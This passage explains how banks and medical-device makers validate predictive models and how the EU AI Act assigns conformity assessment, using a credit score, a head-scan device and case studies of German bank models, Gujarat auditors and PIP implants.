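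The rule requires more data for the scan device. If the device catches all 100 haemorrhages in a test, its maker can claim only that it misses no more than about 3%. To lower that bound to 1%, the device must catch 300 haemorrhages with no misses. If 2% of head scans show a haemorrhage, the maker needs about 15,000 scans, and more if the hospital wants the same assurance for each type of scanner. Hellmeier and colleagues also warn that rare outcomes may leave too few cases for repeated validation and fine-tuning. They suggest that developers artificially enlarge the data for fine-tuning but keep enough real cases for validation.

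### Applicants whom the bank refused

Because the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, its backtest can identify loans it should have refused but not applicants it should have accepted. The Basel test is stricter about missing data, and the bank must count any day with a missing trading result or VaR as an exception.

This gap matters most when a candidate would approve different people. Suppose 10,000 people applied a year ago and the version then in use approved 7,000. The candidate would have approved 6,500 of those people, of whom 195 defaulted, and 500 whom the bank refused. Its default rate would have been 2.8% if all 500 had repaid and 9.9% if none had. The true rate is surely well inside that range, but the bank cannot work it out from its files.

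Banks usually narrow the range by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same recorded facts. This is reasonable if the score alone decided who got a loan. It fails if loan officers approved some applicants with poor scores because of something they learned by talking to them, since those borrowers were probably safer than their files suggest. If the bank refused everyone below a certain score, it has no similar borrowers to compare them with and has to extrapolate.

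Credit-bureau records of loans that refused applicants obtained elsewhere help only if those loans were on similar terms, and no such records exist for people whom every lender refused.

The most reliable remedy is to lend to a small random sample of applicants who fall just below the threshold. If the bank refuses 3,000 people a quarter and approves 2% of them anyway, it makes 60 extra loans. Each represents 50 refused applicants, provided that staff don't remove the riskiest-looking ones from the sample. If nine of the 60 default, the estimated default rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 27%, so the bank would need to pool several quarters to get a useful estimate. The defaults also lose the bank money and leave nine households with debts they can't repay, which is a good reason to keep the sample near the threshold.

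The maker of the scan device is better placed because a radiologist also reads the unflagged scans and can find the haemorrhages that the device missed. The maker still has to turn those readings into usable labels. Hellmeier and colleagues consider repeated validation viable only if staff can obtain the true diagnoses with reasonable effort, and ideally automatically.

### Twelve-month outcomes and quarterly retraining

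Even for the loans it makes, the bank learns the outcomes late. If version 1 of the credit score goes into use on 1 January 2027, its first full outcomes arrive as version 5 takes over, and its last arrive at the end of March 2028, just before version 6 takes over. In general, if outcomes take H months and the bank retrains every R months, a version's first full outcomes arrive H/R versions later and its complete record one version after that. With H = 12 and R = 3, no version has a completed backtest while it is in use. More staff or faster computers would not shorten the delay, because each loan's outcome takes 12 months to observe.

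The delay also affects training. When the bank fits version 5 at the end of 2027, the newest loans with full outcomes date from December 2026, before the bank began using version 1 to approve loans. If version 1 led the bank to approve too many self-employed applicants, for example, the bank cannot use complete outcomes to correct this before version 6.

The bank could retrain less often. If it released a new version every eighteen months, the loans from a version's first six months would complete before that version was replaced. But the bank would be relying on older parameters, and if it retrains quarterly because its applicants change quickly, the lost accuracy may outweigh the added evidence. The problem hardly arises for the scan device, since a radiologist may read the scan within hours, but its maker still has to wait for enough haemorrhage cases.

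The bank can use early missed payments as a proxy for defaults instead of waiting for the defaults themselves. Suppose that 3% of past borrowers missed one of their first two payments, that half of those borrowers later defaulted, and that 2% of the rest did. The overall default rate was then 0.03 × 50% + 0.97 × 2%, or about 3.4%. If 4% of a new version's borrowers miss an early payment, the same calculation gives a forecast of about 3.9%.

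The forecast assumes that early trouble leads to default as often as it used to. A payment holiday would change that relationship, and retraining might too. A version that is better at screening out people who fall behind immediately may still accept borrowers who get into difficulty later, so the proxy could improve without a fall in the default rate. The proxy must also be available quickly, because one that takes three months to observe gives its first results on the day the version is replaced. Missed first payments can be observed sooner, but they are rarer and less informative about the following year.

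**Running versions side by side.** The bank can have a candidate score every applicant while the incumbent makes the decisions. Within a week the bank will know how often the two disagree and on which applicants, but it will have to wait a year to learn which was right, and it may never learn this for applicants the incumbent refused. If the bank delayed the switch until a full quarter's loans had complete outcomes, it would wait fifteen months, and by then the newest loans in the candidate's training data would be more than two years old.

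A quicker method is to have the candidate model score last year's applicants, whose outcomes the bank already knows. Comparing two versions on the same cases also makes the difference between them easier to measure. This method assumes that the bank stored each application as it stood on the day of the decision, and that last year's applicants resemble this year's. It also requires the developers to keep those loans out of the candidate's training data, which is a drawback because they are the bank's most recent. If the developers add them back and refit the model before release, the version they install is not exactly the one they tested.

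**Backtesting the retraining procedure.** The bank can also test its method of producing versions, which includes the rules for selecting loans, the form of the model, the fitting code and the checks before release. A bank that has retrained every quarter for six years and is about to install version 25 has complete records for versions 1 to 20. It can calculate how often the predicted default rate was within, say, one percentage point of the actual rate. A newer bank can reconstruct such a record from its archives by fitting a model at each past date with only the outcomes available then, and testing it on the loans that followed.

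The VaR rule already works much like this. The Code of Federal Regulations requires US banks to update the data behind their VaR at least monthly, but the exception count covers 250 days. A year's exceptions therefore come from about a dozen successive updates, so the count tests the updating process at least as much as the latest parameters. The rule also requires a "rigorous and well-defined process" for re-estimating and updating the models.

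For the quarterly credit score, this is probably the most useful substitute for a completed backtest. It draws on far more outcomes than any single version can supply, and it tests something the bank will still be using next quarter. But even if all 20 versions passed, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate, so as many as one version in seven could still fail. That bound is optimistic, because successive versions share most of their training data and went through the same economy. With reconstructed records, the developers also chose the inputs after seeing how those years turned out, so the period is not truly one "not used in model development".

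A good record for the procedure also cannot rule out a fault in one version. If a data supplier starts recording missed payments as zeros, the next retraining will go wrong however well the previous 20 went, and the bank has to catch the error by checking that version before release. The record applies only while the procedure stays the same, so if the bank replaces its formula with an ensemble of trees, it has to start a new record or reconstruct one from archived applications.

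## Third-party conformity assessment and the EU AI Act's two routes

A bank that has backtested its credit score knows how well the score predicted defaults, but applicants and regulators may have only the bank's word for it. In a conformity assessment, an assessor compares such evidence with stated requirements and issues a formal statement that outsiders can rely on. Under the EU's AI Act, the assessor is a notified body in some cases and the developer itself in many others.

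### The stages of a conformity assessment

A conformity assessment starts from stated requirements, which can be detailed or general, according to the standard vocabulary reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence* (iTeh Standards, 2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies. A detailed requirement might be to find at least 90% of haemorrhages on head CT scans. A general requirement, such as "be appropriately accurate", leaves the assessor to decide what would satisfy it.

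The assessor then gathers evidence, for example by testing the device, reading its design files or interviewing the people who label the scans. A reviewer, preferably someone who did not gather the evidence, checks it against the requirements. If the device meets them, the assessor issues an attestation, such as a certificate or a signed declaration, that identifies the device and the requirements. If it does not, the assessor can refuse. An attestation lets a hospital buy the device without repeating every test. The assessor continues surveillance afterwards because the maker may alter the device or neglect the approved procedures.

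Validation in the banking sense has a wider aim than conformity assessment, because validators also look for weaknesses that no written requirement covers. A credit-scoring model might meet every requirement a conformity assessor checks and still work badly for self-employed applicants. A validation report can still serve as evidence in a conformity assessment.

Audits are another source of evidence. An auditor compares an organisation's records and working practices with the requirements they are supposed to meet. The auditor may confirm that the device's maker tests every release according to its procedure, and still not know whether the device finds haemorrhages.

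A national accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a particular kind of work. The technical report that iTeh Standards reproduces names ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, as the preferred basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI.

A notified body certifies that a system meets the AI Act's requirements, and the provider then declares conformity and takes responsibility for it. This certificate is not a licence, which is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as running a bank. The Act comes closest to licensing in Article 46, which lets a national authority allow a system onto the market before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives.

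### What the AI Act requires

The requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 8 to 15, which make up Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 8 tells providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the other articles require:

- risk management throughout the system's life, including tests before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance (Article 9)
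- training, tuning and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (Article 10)
- technical documentation, which the provider writes before release and keeps up to date (Article 11)
- automatic logs of the system's operation (Article 12)
- instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations (Article 13)
- a design that lets people understand the system's output, override it and stop the system (Article 14)
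- appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

Most of these requirements are general. Article 10, for example, requires a bank to identify gaps in its data, such as the missing repayment records of refused applicants, and work out how to address them. It does not specify how large a gap would make the data insufficiently representative.

Assessors also check the provider's quality management system, which Article 17 requires. This is a set of written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling, changes to the AI system and reporting serious incidents. Unlike a single test result, it gives an assessor some reason to expect the provider to take similar care with the next version.

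The list may become shorter for medical devices and some other products. An addition to Article 2 requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that providers need not meet overlapping requirements.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 assigns each type of high-risk system to a procedure. Annex VI describes internal control, and Annex VII describes the route that involves a notified body.

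| System | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | Annex VI or Annex VII, at the provider's choice, if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise Annex VII | Depends on the standards |
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Annex VI | None |
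| Medical devices and other products under the laws in Section A of Annex I | The procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements and parts of Annex VII added | Usually |

The biometric category excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. For systems in the category, a provider can avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission may issue if standards are late or inadequate. A provider that applies only part of a standard must use Annex VII. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part. When police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, the notified body is replaced by the market surveillance authority, a public body that monitors products already on sale.

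The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also make the Commission responsible for any third-party assessment of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of systems that form part of very large online platforms. The Commission must entrust these assessments to a notified body. The rule for systems built on a company's own model excludes medical devices and other products covered by EU product law, so in practice it will mainly concern biometric systems.

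The device that flags head scans follows the procedure in medical-device law. Its maker cannot use internal control instead by arguing that the device is also one of the "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" listed in Annex III, because the amended Article 43 requires a system that falls into both categories to follow the product procedure.

The amendments are less clear about products whose manufacturers can avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council let these manufacturers keep that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's Section 2 requirements. But under the same paragraph, a manufacturer need not choose a third-party procedure merely because its product contains a high-risk AI safety component. Until standards exist for all those requirements, a manufacturer could cite this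 provision to avoid a notified body, while an authority could cite the earlier condition to require one. This ambiguity matters little for the scan device if medical-device law requires a notified body anyway.

### How a bank assesses its own credit score

Although credit scoring is a high-risk use, Article 43 requires the provider to assess the system itself, through internal control. A bank that develops its own score therefore does the assessment, and if it buys the score from a vendor, the vendor does. A bank that assesses its own score may hire an outside reviewer, but the Act does not require it to, and the review would not replace the bank's assessment.

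Annex VI requires three checks. The bank verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the score meets the Section 2 requirements. It also verifies that the score's development and the arrangements for monitoring it in use match the documentation.

Much of the first check overlaps with model-risk management. If a bank complies with the internal-governance rules in EU financial law, the Act treats it as meeting most of Article 17. The exceptions are the risk management system, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. These exceptions make sense because Article 9, which covers the risk management system, concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than losses to the bank. A validator who has shown that a score predicts losses well may have no evidence on whether the bank,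 using that score, wrongly refuses more applicants from one ethnic group than another.

The second check is the most important, and it depends on the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this to include:

- the system's purpose and its version, with that version's relation to earlier ones
- the origin of the training data and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the reasons for the main design choices
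- the test methods and results, in reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups on which the bank will use the score
- the reasons why the performance metrics suit the system.

A good validation file under the 2011 US guidance would already contain much of this. The bank would mainly have to add material on applicants' rights, human oversight and logging. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists this relief among the main changes to the Act.

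Annex VI does not require the people who carry out the checks to be independent of the developers. The AI Act would let a bank's developers judge whether their own score complies, though the bank may have a separate validation team because of its own policy or banking rules.

If the bank finds that the score complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity. Annex V requires the declaration to identify the system and state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. The bank adds a CE marking, in digital form for software, and registers itself and the score in an EU database. It must keep the declaration and technical documentation for ten years. National authorities can demand to see these documents, but no third party has to examine them before the bank starts scoring applicants.

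Article 27 separately requires a bank to assess how a high-risk credit-scoring system may affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The bank must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they may suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it does not have to wait for approval, so this is not a third-party assessment.

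The Commission could change the route for credit scoring without a new act of Parliament. Article 43 allows it to move any of the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to the notified-body route, in whole or in part. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### What a notified body examines

In the full Annex VII procedure, as Osborne Clarke sets it out, the work proceeds as follows:

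1. The provider asks a notified body to approve its quality management system. It lists the AI systems covered, supplies the documentation for each and declares that it has not made the same application elsewhere.
2. The notified body checks the quality management system against Article 17 and gives the provider a reasoned decision.
3. The provider makes a second application for the particular AI system, with the technical documentation that Annex IV requires.
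4. The notified body examines this documentation. Where its task requires it, the provider must give it full access to the training, tuning and test data, if necessary through a remote connection.
5. The notified body may require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
6. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, the notified body can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters. Intellectual-property and trade-secret law still apply.
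7. The notified body issues a certificate, with any conditions on its validity, or refuses one and gives detailed reasons. If the training data were at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
8. After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically. It may visit the places where staff design and test the system, and may run more tests.

A certificate lasts for at most five years for products covered by Annex I and four years for systems listed in Annex III. The notified body can extend it by the same period after a reassessment. It can also suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider fails to correct it in time. Providers can appeal against its decisions. (They must also tell it about changes that could affect compliance.)

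For the scan device, Article 43 combines this procedure with the one in medical-device law. The notified body checks the quality management system, has the same access to data and the model, can run its own tests and carries out surveillance. The rest comes from medical-device law. The maker can prepare one set of technical documentation for both laws and include the AI Act's tests in those it already performs.

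These powers matter most when the maker's evidence looks good but is incomplete. Suppose the maker reports that the device found 94 of 100 haemorrhages, and the notified body discovers that 90 of the 100 scans came from one manufacturer's scanners. The notified body can ask for results from other scanners. If the maker's reply is weak, it can obtain suitable scans and run the device on them without seeing the model's parameters.

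Testing a system from the outside can miss rare failures, as the rule of three shows. Access to a neural network's parameters might help an assessor investigate a suspected fault, but it does not directly reveal rare failures. A simple credit-scoring formula is easier to read, but the Act does not assign a notified body to examine it.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, and they may not offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The body must have permanent access to staff who understand the relevant kind of AI. If it subcontracts work, it must have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the result, and it remains fully responsible.

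A national authority checks these conditions before notifying the Commission and the other member states. The applicant can start work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if it has no accreditation certificate. The Commission can later investigate doubts about a notified body's competence, and can suspend or withdraw its designation if the member state fails to act.

### Harmonised standards and numerical thresholds

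The Act's requirements are so general that providers and notified bodies need something more specific to work from, which harmonised standards are meant to supply. The European Commission explains in its reply to an Ombudsman's inquiry that it asks one or more of the European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard. It then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

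Authorities presume that a system which follows a cited standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The presumption is limited to those requirements, so a system that follows a standard on logging may still fail on data quality. Providers may use other methods, but must then describe in the technical documentation how their solutions meet the requirements.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first standard for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standards organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision on it in the Official Journal. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and applies to providers in any sector.

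EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, on the quality management system, so it gives a provider little help in showing that a particular model is accurate enough. CEN-CENELEC's claim that the standard "changes everything" is therefore too strong. The standard's legal effect on Article 17 is also slightly uncertain. Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's standardisation request likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. However, a paragraph that the 2026 amendments added to Article 40 refers to a presumption for both sections. In any case, assessors will probably accept compliance with EN 18286 as good evidence under Article 17.

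The standards most directly about the system itself were still drafts in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists unfinished standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, dataset quality and computer vision evaluation. A general framework for AI conformity assessment was also in draft.

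This delay particularly affects biometric systems. Unless the Commission cites standards for the Section 2 requirements or issues common specifications before December 2027, providers of these systems will not be able to choose internal control. Credit-scoring providers could still use internal control without any further standards, but they would have less guidance on what to check.

Standards may settle what a provider should measure and how, but they are unlikely to set one score that every system needs. A minimum AUC for credit-scoring systems would make little sense for a haemorrhage detector, and even among credit-scoring systems a reasonable level depends on the loans and the available data. The titles in Portail Qualité's list, such as "Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems", suggest that the drafts are mostly about methods. Article 15 requires providers to declare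 their accuracy levels and tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it also sets no minimum score.

For now, the provider chooses the threshold and must justify it. Suppose the scan device's maker decides before testing that the device must find 90% of haemorrhages, and it finds 94 of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 87% to 98%. The device passes if the observed rate has to exceed 90%, but fails if the whole interval has to. Had it found 235 of 250, the same observed rate, it would have passed under both rules, though only just under the second. The Act's phrase "probabilistic thresholds" could mean either rule. A careful provider would write down the rule, the sample size and the reasons for both before running the test, and a notified body should ask for that record.

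### The position in December 2026

Under the amended Act, Section 2 will apply to credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. It will apply to medical devices and similar products from 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months. The European Parliament and Council say in the recitals that they delayed these dates mainly because standards and national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment were late, which placed a heavier burden on companies than expected.

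Article 43 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter and the assessment procedures are in Section 5. A provider can therefore prepare an assessment now, although the requirements are not yet binding. A credit score already in use on 2 December 2027 will come under the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date, so the Act's effect on existing scores depends partly on whether quarterly retraining counts as such a change.

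It is unclear how many notified bodies EU countries have designated under the AI Act. Article 35 requires the Commission to keep a public list showing which activities each body may carry out. To speed up designation, the amendments let organisations seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law submit a single application and undergo a joint assessment, where the product law provides for this.

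They also let notified bodies that already assess medical devices check the AI Act's requirements, if the authorities have verified their independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, their power is temporary and lasts eighteen months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before medical devices have to meet the requirements. Article 43, which carries more legal weight than the recital, sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. Even so, the maker of the scan device should ask its notified body early whether it intends to apply.

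## Where internal validation falls short of third-party assessment

In the EU, the maker of the scan device will need a notified body's approval, while a bank may assess its own credit score. How much applicants lose by this depends on what an outside assessor would add to the bank's own validation. The argument that internal validation is no substitute has five premises:

1. The firm that develops the model also pays the validator.
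2. The validator measures the firm's possible financial losses, not harm to applicants or patients.
3. Nobody outside the firm sets a result that the model must achieve.
4. Validation produces no statement that outsiders can rely on.
5. When no theory explains a fitted model, a validator finds it harder to judge whether its design is sound.

All five reasons apply to a US bank that validates its own credit score. But some also apply to notified bodies, so those are poor reasons to prefer a notified body to internal validation.

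| | Validation in a US bank | Internal control under the AI Act | Notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the assessor | The bank | The provider | The provider |
| Whose harm counts | The bank's | That of the people affected | That of the people affected |
| Who sets the threshold | The bank | The provider | The provider, though the notified body can reject it |
| What outsiders receive | Usually nothing | The provider's own declaration | A certificate and the provider's declaration |
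| What the assessor can see | Everything the bank has | Everything the provider has | Documents and data, and the model itself if other means fail |

### The five premises and the credit score

Suppose a validator finds that the latest retrained score underestimates defaults among self-employed applicants, and that fixing it would delay a new loan product. The validator and the head of lending both work for the same chief executive. A separate reporting line helps, but the bank still pays the validator, just as it would pay an outside firm it hired. A firm with forty clients can object more safely because it would survive losing one, but it also has a reason to be lenient if leniency attracts new clients. This premise therefore mainly supports changing who selects and pays the assessor.

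The bank's refusals are the clearest example of the premise about harm. If the bank earns $300 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on a default, it breaks even when 5,000p = 300(1 − p), where p is the probability of default, or p = 5.7%. It therefore refuses applicants whose probability of default is 6%. A validator who measures only the bank's losses has no reason to object, even though 94 out of 100 of these applicants would have repaid.

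The bank also loses little when the score is wrong about a small group. Suppose the score overstates the risk of recent immigrants, so the bank refuses 2,000 a year who would have repaid. It forgoes $600,000, or 0.015% of a $4 billion portfolio, and the validator could reasonably record this as a minor limitation.

An outside firm applying the same definition of risk as the internal validators would reach the same verdict. The verdict would change under a different requirement, such as the AI Act's rule that risk management must cover fundamental rights. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU obligations that protect those rights, so a bank may have to report a score that unlawfully discriminates even if the bank has lost no money.

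The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance refers to deviations outside the bank's own "established performance thresholds", which a bank can loosen after a candidate model fails. The AI Act requires thresholds to be set in advance but lets the provider choose them. For some properties, even the measure is open to dispute. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from each of two groups, and 900 in one group and 800 in the other would repay. A perfect score approves exactly those people, so it passes a test that compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, but fails one that requires equal approval rates among all applicants. Anisetti and colleagues point out that machine learning lacks accepted, rigorous definitions of properties such as fairness and robustness, and argue that each definition should include the method of checking it. Until a standard supplies such definitions, an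 outside assessor has to choose one or accept the provider's choice.

US practice lacks a validation statement for outsiders. A validation report goes to the bank's managers and perhaps its supervisor, so a refused applicant can't rely on it. The EU's declaration of conformity partly fills this gap, but the bank that validated the model also signs the declaration.

On its own, the lack of theory favours an internal validator, because an external one finds an ensemble of trees just as hard to explain and knows less about the bank's products and data. The lack of theory is a more serious problem when combined with the validator's pay. If a parameter in a logistic formula has the wrong sign, the developers have to account for it. With several hundred trees, they can usually offer a plausible explanation for an odd result, and a validator who would rather avoid a dispute can accept it.

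### German banks' own default estimates

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether banks' estimates of default risk are biased in the banks' favour. In 2007 Germany began to let banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, the minimum equity with which they must fund their loans. The models estimated each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower requirement. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted this method. The rules required these 45 banks to validate their approved models every year.

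The banks moved their loan portfolios to the new method in stages, because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio first. For several years, a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement in some portfolios but not in others. The researchers looked for companies that had borrowed from two banks when only one bank's estimate counted towards its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the same probability for the same company in the same year, but the estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

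Comparison with actual defaults between 2008 and 2012 suggests that the banks' default estimates were too low where they counted. Those estimates averaged 1.8%, while between 2.1% and 3.0% of borrowers defaulted each year. The estimates that did not count averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of those borrowers defaulted each year.

The capital formula rewards a small reduction most when the estimate is already low, and that is where the banks were furthest off. Behn and colleagues divided the 237,985 loan records for which the estimates counted into four equal groups:

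| Estimated probability of default | Actual default rate ÷ average estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the estimates | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By one rough calculation, using actual default rates would have required banks to hold another €34.7 billion of equity, 76% more than the existing requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company.

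The banks do not seem to have simply lowered their estimates. Estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly when a portfolio moved to the new method, and such a fall would have attracted the supervisors' attention. By 2009, estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform understated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans granted in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff may have stopped entering unfavourable impressions of a company into the models. The models whose estimates counted were also slightly better at ranking borrowers, so a validator who checked only the ranking would have preferred them.

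A more innocent explanation is that a bank whose model happens to be too optimistic about a company may offer the best terms and win the loan, so its portfolio fills up with borrowers whose risk it has underestimated. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they note that banks charged more interest on the loans with underestimated risks, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier than estimated. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 records. In either case, the estimates were wrong in the banks' favour, and annual validation did not correct them.

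The study also partly supports the worry about discretion. Some banks estimated only the probability of default, while others also estimated how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. The second method gave banks more freedom, and loans under it had lower capital requirements but higher losses. Most of these differences were not statistically significant in the stricter comparisons.

The results cover corporate loans of at least €1.5 million and don't transfer directly to a consumer credit score. A bank saves money if it underestimates risk when calculating capital, but it loses money if it makes the same error when approving loans, so it has good reason to correct the error there. It has much less reason to correct an error that makes it refuse good applicants. If the bank uses one score for both purposes, the validator should also expect pressure towards low risk estimates.

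### Supervisors' approval and Article 17

Bank supervisors approve some internal models, which is a form of outside assessment because supervisors work for the public and can refuse approval. But they had approved the German models too, and Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would have solved the problem, since banks would adapt their behaviour to any fixed rule.

Supervisors missed the error partly because they examined hundreds of models one at a time. In the safest group, the banks' average estimate was 0.06%, but the actual default rate was 0.53%. If one model covers 100 such companies, the probability of seeing no default in a year is 0.9947^100, or about 59%, so the model will usually appear accurate. Across the group's roughly 59,500 records, the banks' estimates implied about 36 defaults, but about 315 occurred. No bank's validator could have made that comparison,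 because it requires data from every bank. A supervisor could have, which is probably the best reason to involve one. However, a score that a bank uses only to accept or refuse applicants doesn't need this kind of approval.

Another reply is that the AI Act itself relies on self-assessment for most of the uses it lists as high-risk. For an EU bank, the alternative to its own validation is therefore the Act's internal control procedure, which does not require checkers as independent as those on a separate validation team.

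The Act also lets banks meet ten of the thirteen elements that Article 17 lists for a quality management system by following the internal-governance rules in EU financial law. These ten include design control, testing and validation procedures, data management, record-keeping, the management of modifications and a clear allocation of responsibility. The other three are risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. Banks must also take any relevant harmonised standards into account.

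Further provisions let a bank keep the Act's technical documentation and logs with its financial records. Under Article 26, a bank that uses a high-risk system meets the user's duty to monitor it by complying with the same governance rules. A bank that builds its own scoring system is both provider and user, so the rule for users saves it little work because it must still set up the provider's monitoring after release.

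Article 17 covers the bank's procedures. The score must still meet the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, and the bank must still carry out internal control. Following the US guidance would not satisfy Article 17, because the governance rules have to come from EU financial law.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outside assessors can also be biased in favour of the firm they assess. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The rules included sensible safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an auditor could serve a plant for at most three consecutive years, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants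 paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and the state regulator. They left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
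- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

To check the usual system, the engineers also took measurements at some of the 240 plants without telling the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

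The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the result. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The plants had reason to take the reports seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

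The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeat measurements. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

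Particle readings are easier to check than most claims about a learned model. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the result with a legal limit. The scan device is nearly as easy to check, since another laboratory could run the same version on new scans. For the credit score, a second assessor could recalculate the results for loans the bank made, but could not find out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

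### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that it had filled with industrial instead of medical-grade silicone. PIP had appointed a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, which certified the company. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reports that about 300,000 women had received the implants, while FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) reports more than 400,000 in 68 countries.

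One of the women sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2017 the court ruled that the medical-device law of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A notified body could therefore meet its legal duties without ever examining an implant.

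The business records might have exposed the fraud by showing that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the assessors had said they checked PIP's raw-material records, and that France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, later held that they should then have investigated further.

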